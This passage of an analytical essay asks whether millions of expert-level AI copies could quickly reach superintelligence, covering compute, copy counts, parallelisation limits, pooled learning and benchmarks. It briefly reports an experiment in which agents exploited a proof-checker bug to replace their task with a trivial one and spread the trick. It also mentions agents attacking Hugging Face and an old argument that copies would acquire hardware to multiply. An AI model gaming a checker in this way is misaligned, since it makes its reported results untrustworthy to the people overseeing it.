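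The other option is to pay experts to write problems with solutions, or grading guides that a program can apply to a model's attempts. The s1 paper included a small example, 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics with handwritten solutions. Commercial efforts are much larger. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour to write tasks and build financial models.

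Nobody has published a full count of the experts doing this work. Mercor, one of the companies that recruit them, said in late 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and was paying them over $1.5 million a day. If they earned an average of $90 an hour, which is a guess, they would be working about 17,000 hours a day, or some 3,000 full-time years of work every year. Some of that work goes into testing models rather than training them.

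The expense of creating a training task looks different from a teacher's salary, because developers can use the same task to train every later model, and every copy of those models benefits. But the work still takes human time, which should count as development time, and headlines about training in minutes or hours leave it out.

### What "almost instantly" can mean

The first model to reach expert level in a field has usually taken a long time to develop. Chess took 47 years and driving took decades, and both are narrower than medicine or law. Adapting an existing model usually takes minutes or days if the base model is suitable and good examples exist. Copying a trained model is always quick because the copy needs no training, although running it takes compute.

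After the first expert-level model, the pace of progress depends on how long each later model takes to train and how much research is needed between runs. Developers could complete 39 consecutive four-month runs in the time it takes to train a surgeon, and 15 in the time it takes to train an English solicitor. If each run first needed a year of new research, those numbers would fall to nine and three. Nine generations of models might be enough to reach superintelligence, but three would support the claim much less well, so the year of research matters far more than the four months of training.

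## How many copies of a trained model can run at once

Copying a trained model takes about a minute. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a normal speed inside a data centre, moves it in 80 seconds. If every machine that receives the file passes it on at the same speed, the number of machines that hold it doubles every 80 seconds and exceeds 65,000 after about 21 minutes. Real networks are less efficient, but even a whole day would be negligible compared with thirteen years of surgical training.

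Running the copies is harder than making them, because it requires loading the weights into the memory of AI chips and powering the chips.

### Chips, memory and power

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through these limits for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. Its example machine is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory in total.

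The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes just under a millisecond. Serving one user at a time would leave the processors mostly idle, so operators have the rack generate the next token for hundreds of users in the same pass. Those users all share one set of weights, so a single file in memory can support hundreds of running copies.

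The savings from sharing eventually run out because the chips must also compute each user's token and read stored notes on the text that the user's copy is working with, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI calculates that the rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 users at once. Beyond that, each extra user only slows the others. Doubling the number of copies then halves the speed of each, so the number of copies means little without their speed.

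Copies that work with longer texts take up more of the machine. When each user's text is 25,000 tokens long, the rack reaches its maximum output with 130 users instead of 870. Epoch AI checked its arithmetic against 111 test runs, found that the chips reached only about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and corrected for both. It then estimated what the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce. The last column of the table scales that estimate down to 100,000 chips, the number OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra.

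| Text each copy works with | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Copies on 100,000 chips, at 35 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 17 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 5 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 400,000 |

In the middle row, 6 billion tokens a second shared among 3.4 million chips is about 1,760 per chip, enough for 50 copies that each write 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI thinks that is the slowest speed users will accept. The bottom row is probably the most relevant to expert work, because a patient's records, a contract dispute or a large program can easily reach 128,000 tokens. Frontier models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the numbers in every row.

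Electricity is a separate limit, since a data centre can't run more chips than its supply allows. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 when both serve the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model at a set speed. That is a vendor's best case, but it suggests that newer chips let a site run many more copies without drawing more power. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, names processors, memory and power as the constraints, but doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States.

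### Two ways to count

The number of copies that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute needed to match one worker's output. Forecasters have estimated the compute per worker from either the human brain or the amount of text a worker processes.

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied both methods to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. If the chips reached 5% to 30% of their rated speed, they could carry out about 10^25 operations a day. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so the chips could do as many operations as about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000.

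The token method starts from the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated usage directly at 20 trillion tokens a day, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of about 80 million workers.

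That figure treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought. Epoch AI tested this assumption with data from METR, an organisation that gives AI models software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens cover a day's work for only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's final estimate uses both conversions and has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

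Epoch AI says its count is about 500 times the brain-based count, but its figures don't give that ratio. The count of 7 million is about 60 times as large as the brain-based count, and the uncorrected count of 80 million is about 700 times as large.

The factor of 700 comes entirely from how much compute each method assigns to one worker. If 10^25 operations yield 19 trillion tokens, GPT-5 can write at the speed of human thought using about 4.4 trillion operations a second. The brain estimate is 10^15 operations a second, about 230 times as many. The remaining factor of three is there because the brain method counts compute for 24 hours a day, while the token method counts only an eight-hour shift.

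A brain also sees, moves a body and learns continuously, none of which GPT-5 did while writing, and nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. The brain-based count is useful for estimating how many human-level systems future hardware could run when the brain is the only working example. The token count is better for estimating how much work a company's chips can do with an existing model. For the claim about superintelligence, the best guide would be the number of tokens an expert-level model uses on real expert tasks. The METR correction comes closest, though it covers only software.

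### What the estimates have been

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, gave the largest early estimate. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that training it would take far more compute than running it. If a training run uses as much compute as one copy would use in several hundred million years, the same compute can run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and expected the copies to earn money and rent hardware to run even more copies.

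The same calculation with current figures gives far fewer copies. If 100,000 chips can run between 400,000 and 17 million copies, the compute from a 100-day training run on those chips could run between about 110,000 and 4.7 million copies for a year. Karnofsky wrote before ChatGPT existed and was considering a much larger training run some years in the future, so his essay now matters mainly as the origin of the argument.

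In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company could run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on the 6% of its compute expected to go to AI research assistants. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated 7 million for OpenAI, but only for tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

The most recent estimate covers the whole world. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, because manufacturers can't make enough of it. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be built with the memory that suppliers should ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The full report, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* collection, estimates that 33 to 171 million frontier-model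 agents could run at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The result depends most on the choice of model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less computing power to run, Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion agents from the same hardware, which together work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

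| Estimate | Hardware | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | the compute that trained the first human-level AI | copies, each running for a year | several hundred million |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 6% of one leading company's compute, end of 2027 | copies at 50 times human thinking speed | about 1 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | human workers' output, on tasks GPT-5 could do | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
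| Li and Bye, October 2026 | memory shipped worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | frontier-model agents running at once | 33 to 171 million |

The increase from 7 million to 33 million or more doesn't measure a year's growth, because Epoch AI first counted eight-hour workers at one company and then round-the-clock agents on everyone's chips.

### How fast each copy works

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a model can absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His evidence was that models read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. At 500 words a page, a model reads about 15,000 words a minute, some 60 times as fast as a person reading 250 words a minute, and writes about 1,500, nearly 40 times as fast as a person typing 40.

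Current models do much of their reasoning by writing it out, so their writing speed can also be compared with the speed of human thought, which makes their advantage smaller. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, about a quarter of the speed at which Amodei's model writes. Forecasters disagree partly because they assume different speeds for human thought. AI 2027's 50-fold speedup means 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. By Epoch AI's figure, the same copies would be nearly 80 times as fast as a person.

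Speed also depends on the job. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts 6.8 million digital employees and argues that in code and documents they could produce as much as 68 to 680 million people. They have no such advantage with ordinary desktop software, because they have to click through menus and wait for windows to load, as people do. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent in early 2026 succeeded about as often as people did (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

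### Falling prices and growing capacity

The number of copies that can run on a fixed budget grows quickly even if the hardware stays the same. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, measured on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. At that rate the cost falls about 13-fold in a year, so a task that costs $10 now would cost about 77 cents in a year and 6 cents a year later.

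If that rate held for professional work, a company that could afford 100,000 copies of the first expert-level model could afford 1.3 million equally good copies a year later on the same budget. The rate may be slower for long professional tasks than for benchmark questions. Developers also tend to spend the savings on stronger models that cost more to run, so the newest model doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast.

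Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier, and found that raw compute had grown 2.6-fold and the capacity to run agents 4.6-fold.

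The difference comes from memory. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has already read 262,000 tokens and then processes about 1,000 new ones. On that measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because the next chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. When it tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

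Multiplying 13 by 4.6 would exaggerate the growth in copies, since better chips are part of the reason that prices fall.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the new capacity will be fully used. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage, with demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. By October, Li and Bye thought a glut was possible. They calculated that if 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue was on course for about $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A glut would strengthen the argument for fast progress because developers could use idle chips for AI research, whereas in a shortage each research copy would displace a paying customer.

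### How a count goes wrong

Developers need some of their chips for training and experiments, but many counts assume that every chip is available for running copies. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models in 2025. Even together, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of global AI compute that year, though Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole.

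If one company had a tenth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate and used 44% of it to run models, it could run 1.5 to 7.5 million agents at once instead of 33 to 171 million. They would work as many hours as 6 to 32 million full-time employees, but most would probably be serving customers. Even these numbers are probably too high for any given date, because chips take time to install after they ship, and Epoch AI notes that some may never go into service.

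A count of workers can also come out too high if it includes text that the model has already processed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on the OpenRouter platform come from text they have already read. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, and the model mostly looks it up instead of processing it again. Dividing all of those tokens by a worker's daily 240,000 would overstate the number of workers almost sevenfold.

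Epoch AI's 2025 estimate contains a milder version of this mistake. Epoch AI checked its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day against Google's 35 trillion, but its 2026 article concludes that Google's totals very likely include what the models read as well as what they write. If the models read eight tokens for each one they write, as that article assumes, Google's models would have written only about 4 trillion.

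Difficult work takes far more compute than easy work. Even among METR's software tasks that take a person about an hour, GPT-5's token use varied tenfold. SemiAnalysis's GDPx test, which has long, realistic tasks in 11 fields and an eight-hour limit on each, gives a rough price for harder work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports the results from November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks at an average of $51 per attempt, while Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.

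If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each completed task cost about $430 with Opus 5.5 and $150 with Carbon. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 does the same work for $1 to $10. At that rate a day of the engineer's time costs $400 to $800, so on the hardest work the model's price advantage may be small or absent. The effective number of copies also falls, because at a 12% success rate a company needs about eight attempts for each finished task, and someone still has to check which one succeeded.

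The most common mistake is to count copies as workers when they can do only part of a job. SemiAnalysis found that every model it tested scored zero on the legal tasks, and even a hundred million agents that can't finish a lawyer's task can't replace one lawyer. The overall scores probably understate what some of the leading models can do, because safety filters held them back in other fields. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work in November 2026, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

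Partial automation also limits how much extra copies can increase output. If copies can take over 80% of every engineer's work at a firm and people have to do the other 20%, the firm can produce at most five times as much as before, however many copies it runs.

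## What many copies can do that one expert cannot

The argument for a fast route to superintelligence depends on copies being able to pool what they learn and divide a single job among themselves. If they only worked side by side, running more of them would be like hiring more experts.

### Pooling what the copies learn

Hinton's version of the argument describes a cycle:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
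2. Each copy studies different data, such as case law, medical journals or engineering manuals.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to do better on the data it has just studied.
4. A program averages the proposed changes, one weight at a time.
5. Every copy applies the average, so all the copies are identical again and the next round can start.

Suppose one weight has a value of 0.500 in all three copies of a model. Training on case law would raise it by 0.006 in the first copy, training on medical journals would lower it by 0.002 in the second, and training on engineering manuals would raise it by 0.002 in the third. The average is a rise of 0.002, so all three copies set the weight to 0.502. The engineering copy has never seen a court judgment, but its weights now reflect a little of what the law copy learned. A real model does this for all its weights, over many rounds.

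Averaging works because each copy proposes changing a weight in proportion to the slope of its error, meaning how quickly the error falls as the weight moves. The average of several slopes is the slope of the average error, so the copies end up where one copy would have been if it had studied all the data in a single step. This holds only if every copy calculates its slopes from the same weights. If the copies have drifted apart, averaging them can produce a model that is worse than any of them. A thousand copies together take only one step per round, so they study a thousand times as much data as one copy but don't necessarily learn a thousand times as fast.

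Speech is far slower. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces about 120 bits a second, counting each word as six characters of plain text. For the trillion-weight model in the previous section, one full set of changes is as large as the model file, which takes 80 seconds to send inside a data centre. A person would have to talk without a break for about 2,100 years to convey as many bits. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits are tiny adjustments that matter little on their own. A warning that two drugs react badly together takes three seconds to say and can change how a doctor prescribes for life, because the doctor already knows medicine.

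People can't average what they know because no two brains have the same wiring, so a change that helps one brain would be meaningless in another. Hinton compares the brain to analogue hardware, which saves power by exploiting the quirks of each machine. What such a machine has learned is lost when the machine fails, unless a newer one has learned to imitate its outputs. Hinton sees human teaching as this kind of imitation. Digital chips must be manufactured precisely, but they can all run exactly the same model.

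Models from different companies can't average their weights either, but one can learn from another's outputs. The s1 model, for example, was trained on 1,000 worked answers from Gemini. Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's decisions can be a poor way to learn to make them. If a surgeon operates only on patients who are likely to survive, a model trained on the records may underestimate the operation's risk.

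### Learning on the job

Developers use averaging during training, and Hinton credits it with letting chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. After training, the weights of most models stay fixed, so a copy that learns on Monday how a client likes contracts drafted won't know it on Tuesday unless the information was stored outside the model.

Developers have three substitutes for learning on the job. An agent can keep notes, software can retrieve relevant documents for the model, and the developer can use records of past work to train the next version. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the current approach as large collections of text files that software inserts at the right moment, and says Claude's memory often brings up something irrelevant. It envisages instead a worker whose weights change every night. Every copy can read the same notes at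 once, but a junior lawyer who has read a partner's notes on contracts is still worse at drafting than one who has drafted fifty and had them corrected.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results about five out of ten. Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) accepts that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks. Its main objection to forecasts that AI will soon replace office workers is that models don't improve with months of feedback as a human assistant does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Dario Amodei was more hopeful.

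One answer to Patel is that a company can train its own version of a model on its own work. This helps that company, but the separately trained versions are hard to combine. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, argues that copies with identical weights can all adopt any extra training that one of them receives. A commenter replied that training a model for one task slightly worsens it at others, so nobody could merge a million separately trained versions into one model that does all million tasks equally well.

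In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also expected diminishing returns from pooling what copies learn. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing that the others had missed. How quickly the returns diminish probably depends on the profession. If 100,000 copies each saw 20 patients a day, together they would see two million a day, including about two with a disease that affects one patient in a million. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 30 years sees 150,000 and would probably never meet that disease.

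By November 2026 Patel had changed the forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still objected that current models were worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The new forecast rests on Patel's expectation that AI research done by AI will produce models that are capable in the general way people are.

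For the claim about superintelligence, a model's inability to learn on the job matters mostly before the gap opens. A model that can't improve with experience doesn't yet do a professional's whole job, so in many professions it hasn't reached expert level. If developers solve this problem on the way to expert level, the copies will already be able to pool what they learn at work when the gap opens.

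### Dividing the work

The usual rule for dividing work is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers with several processors. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a job takes one expert 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that must be done in order because each depends on the one before.

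| Copies, each as fast as the expert | Days to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.01 | 9.99 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 |

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 saves less than a day, and no number of copies makes the job more than ten times as fast. Making each copy faster also shortens the steps that can't be split. If every copy worked ten times as fast as the expert, the minimum time would fall from ten days to one. Amdahl's law applies only within a single job, so a law firm with 10,000 unrelated contracts could give one to each of 10,000 copies.

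The law assumes that copies can share the rest of the work perfectly, which is optimistic. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory makes twice as many goods, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run more tests at once.

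Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and background material, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Genewein and colleagues argue that human organisations need many layers of management because a chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive more or less could.

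Measurements of large teams of agents are less encouraging. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam explains that doubling output takes four times as many copies if output grows with the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it grows with their number to the power of 0.1. He finds that the gains are even weaker when larger teams attempt harder problems, with each tenfold increase in agents adding no more than the previous one did. More agents mostly help to solve many problems sooner. Naam concedes that the experiments are few and imperfect.

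Teams can also become too big to agree. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a study from NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group exchanged guesses until at least 85% agreed for three rounds in a row. Groups of 16 did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into rival camps. That number is specific to the game, and developers may be able to train agents to cooperate better. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to send messages, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and Pathways AI notes that leaders emerged among them based on what each had found out.

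### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known result from a large team of agents is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

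OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that they don't. It also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a similar question about fluids without internal friction (viscosity). The researchers then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the team's role to a bumble bee's.

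The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If the 10,000 agents produced all of that, they averaged 13 million tokens each and about three messages an hour. METR's software tasks imply a rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day of human work. At that rate, 130 billion tokens correspond to roughly 65 to 650 years of one person's work. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from an older model doing a different kind of work.

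Mathematics suited this method because groups could try many approaches at once and needed only one to succeed. They didn't have to wait for laboratory work, and a computer could verify the proof. The answer was also a counterexample, a single flow that breaks down. In the November essay, Patel accepts that AI has made most of its progress in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is little evidence it can ask powerful new questions. Legal strategies have no equivalent of Lean, so if 10,000 agents each proposed one, someone would still have to choose among them.

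The result doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI reported no run on the same problem with fewer agents. The model was also new and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it was replaced by a further-trained version during the effort. A hundred copies might have found the proof in a few weeks, or they might not have found it at all.

### Whether identical copies think too much alike

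Trammell objects that copies share their biases. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to sharing out the work and to the variety that comes from specialisation. They consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from such variety.

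The usual reply is that copies can specialise. To plan a chemical plant, one copy could spend months studying chemical engineering while others learned accounting and industrial automation. Developers could also train a specialist once, run thousands of copies while demand lasts, and then switch them off without losing anything. Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually be more varied than human teams, since neural networks are easier to reshape than brains.

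Copies that specialise through extra training in different fields, though, are no longer identical, so they can't pool what they learn by averaging their weights. Specialists that share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and notes can keep pooling, but they will probably think more alike. According to Genewein and colleagues, most specialisation today is of this superficial kind, and groups of agents gain mainly from working in parallel. Even a copy trained in accounting may share the blind spots of one trained in chemical engineering, because knowing different things doesn't necessarily make them think differently. A developer who wants more variety could train a second model from scratch, but that would take another full training run.

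The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that a team of copies of one model can be varied enough to solve some hard problems. However, people supplied part of the variety by assigning different versions of the problem and encouraging the groups to try different approaches.

### One flaw in every copy

If copies think alike, they also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three doctors has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of tumour on a scan. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. If three copies of a model have the same 10% miss rate but always miss the same tumours, all three will miss it once in ten cases, so the second and third opinions add nothing. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary a little from one attempt to the next and copies can have different instructions.

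Pooling can make this worse. If a faulty automatic checker marks the work of a thousand copies, averaging builds the fault into every copy. Averaging does dilute an error when only one of the thousand picks it up, for example by training on a corrupt file.

Errors can also spread between copies through messages. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace the problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to penalise the cheats or reach the experimenters.

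Shared weights also make a known flaw easier to correct. A developer can fix every copy with one update, whereas a medical school that had taught a mistake would have to reach each graduate separately. But until someone notices the flaw, it affects every user of the model.

### Whether a million expert copies would already be superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. By "human-level" they mean the level of the median person. No number of median people can do a cardiologist's job, so the argument is more convincing for expert-level copies.

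Amdahl's law limits how much many copies can speed up a project, but it limits human teams too. In the ten-year contest that sets the bar for superintelligence, copies that work ten times as fast as the experts could in principle follow the same plan, including the steps that can't be split, and finish in one year. The argument for many copies is much weaker without the extra speed. If four of the ten years consisted of steps that had to follow one another, copies working at human speed would need at least four years, however many there were.

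Waiting for physical processes is a bigger problem. If the plan includes a two-year clinical trial, the copies can't finish in one year, however many there are and however fast they think. They might still finish several years before the human team, but not by the factor of ten that Genewein and colleagues suggest.

The copies would also lack some of the human team's advantages. People get better at a problem over ten years of working on it, while copies with fixed weights would depend on notes and retraining to improve. The 20,000 experts would have different educations, so they would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Speed could make up for some of this, since copies that finish early can try again. Expert-level copies could therefore plausibly meet the bar in mathematics and much of software soon after they exist. The bar also covers medicine, where they would have to wait for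 trial results.

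## Testing whether a model does an expert's work or only passes the exams

The argument's timeline starts when a model reaches expert level, so anyone who takes an exam result as proof of that level will start it too early.

Evidence that a model has reached expert level comes in three forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

- An exam sets questions with known answers. It is cheap to run and measures what a model knows.
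- In a blind comparison, a model and a professional do the same piece of work, and other professionals judge the results without knowing who made which.
- In a practice trial, a model works on live cases with clients, patients or colleagues, and researchers measure the outcome.

An employer can infer more from a person's exam result than from a model's. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost always remember last week's meeting and ask for help when instructions make no sense. The exam doesn't need to test those abilities because nearly every human candidate has them, but a model can pass without them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an early example. By 2018, language models had outscored people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

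### Exams across many fields

The broadest exam is Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in more than 100 fields wrote for AI models. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the leading systems answered about 25% correctly by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

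Scores did rise, but the first scores and the 2026 scores are not quite comparable. The exam's makers kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The 2026 scores also come from models that could use tools.

The exam is good evidence of breadth. A cardiologist might answer a few of the medical questions and almost none on ancient languages or particle physics, while a single model now gets about three-quarters of all the questions right. Breadth matters because superintelligence has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks. But every question has a short answer that a program or a grader can mark, and professionals spend little of their day on questions like that.

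The best models now score close to the maximum on older exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the best score rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 96% for Astra. When models score this high, a buyer can't tell from a two-point difference which would make the better chemist.

### Blind comparison of finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on the things professionals produce, such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and spreadsheets. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

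For each task, a professional and a model both produce the finished work. Other people from the same occupation then judge blind whether the model's version is better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, as Gizmodo describes. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

In September 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, while GPT-5 reached 38.8%. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Aigazine. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

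Parity with a professional is above 50% when the score counts ties as well as wins. If graders call a share *t* of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, two equally good workers each win or tie 50% + *t*/2 of the time. With one pair in ten tied, parity is 55%. Opus 4.1 was therefore below parity. GPT-5.2's 70.9% was above parity unless graders called more than 42% of the pairs ties, which seems unlikely.

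The professionals in GDPval have 14 years' experience on average, which is more than expert level requires. A model that beats them most of the time has therefore passed expert level on this kind of task.

The test is limited mainly by the kind of task it uses. The task writer has already worked out what the client wants, collected the files and described the product, which can be the harder part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the instructions included more context, so a score depends partly on how much of the thinking a person has already done. The model also cannot ask the client questions and does not have to defend its answer.

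Presentation accounts for some of the wins. Gizmodo notes that Opus 4.1 was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won or tied 48% of the time on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won or tied 22% of the time. Good layout can't help with plain text, though those tasks may also have been harder.

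GDPval's occupations include lawyers and mechanical engineers but not physicians, so it can't show whether a model can do a physician's work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives no GDPval score but lists other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench (41.4%) and Agents' Last Exam (59.3%). These scores are the share of tasks completed, while GDPval's measure how often a model's work is preferred in a comparison, so they don't mean that Astra is worse than GPT-5.5. They show how much harder it is to finish a job than to be preferred.

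### Law

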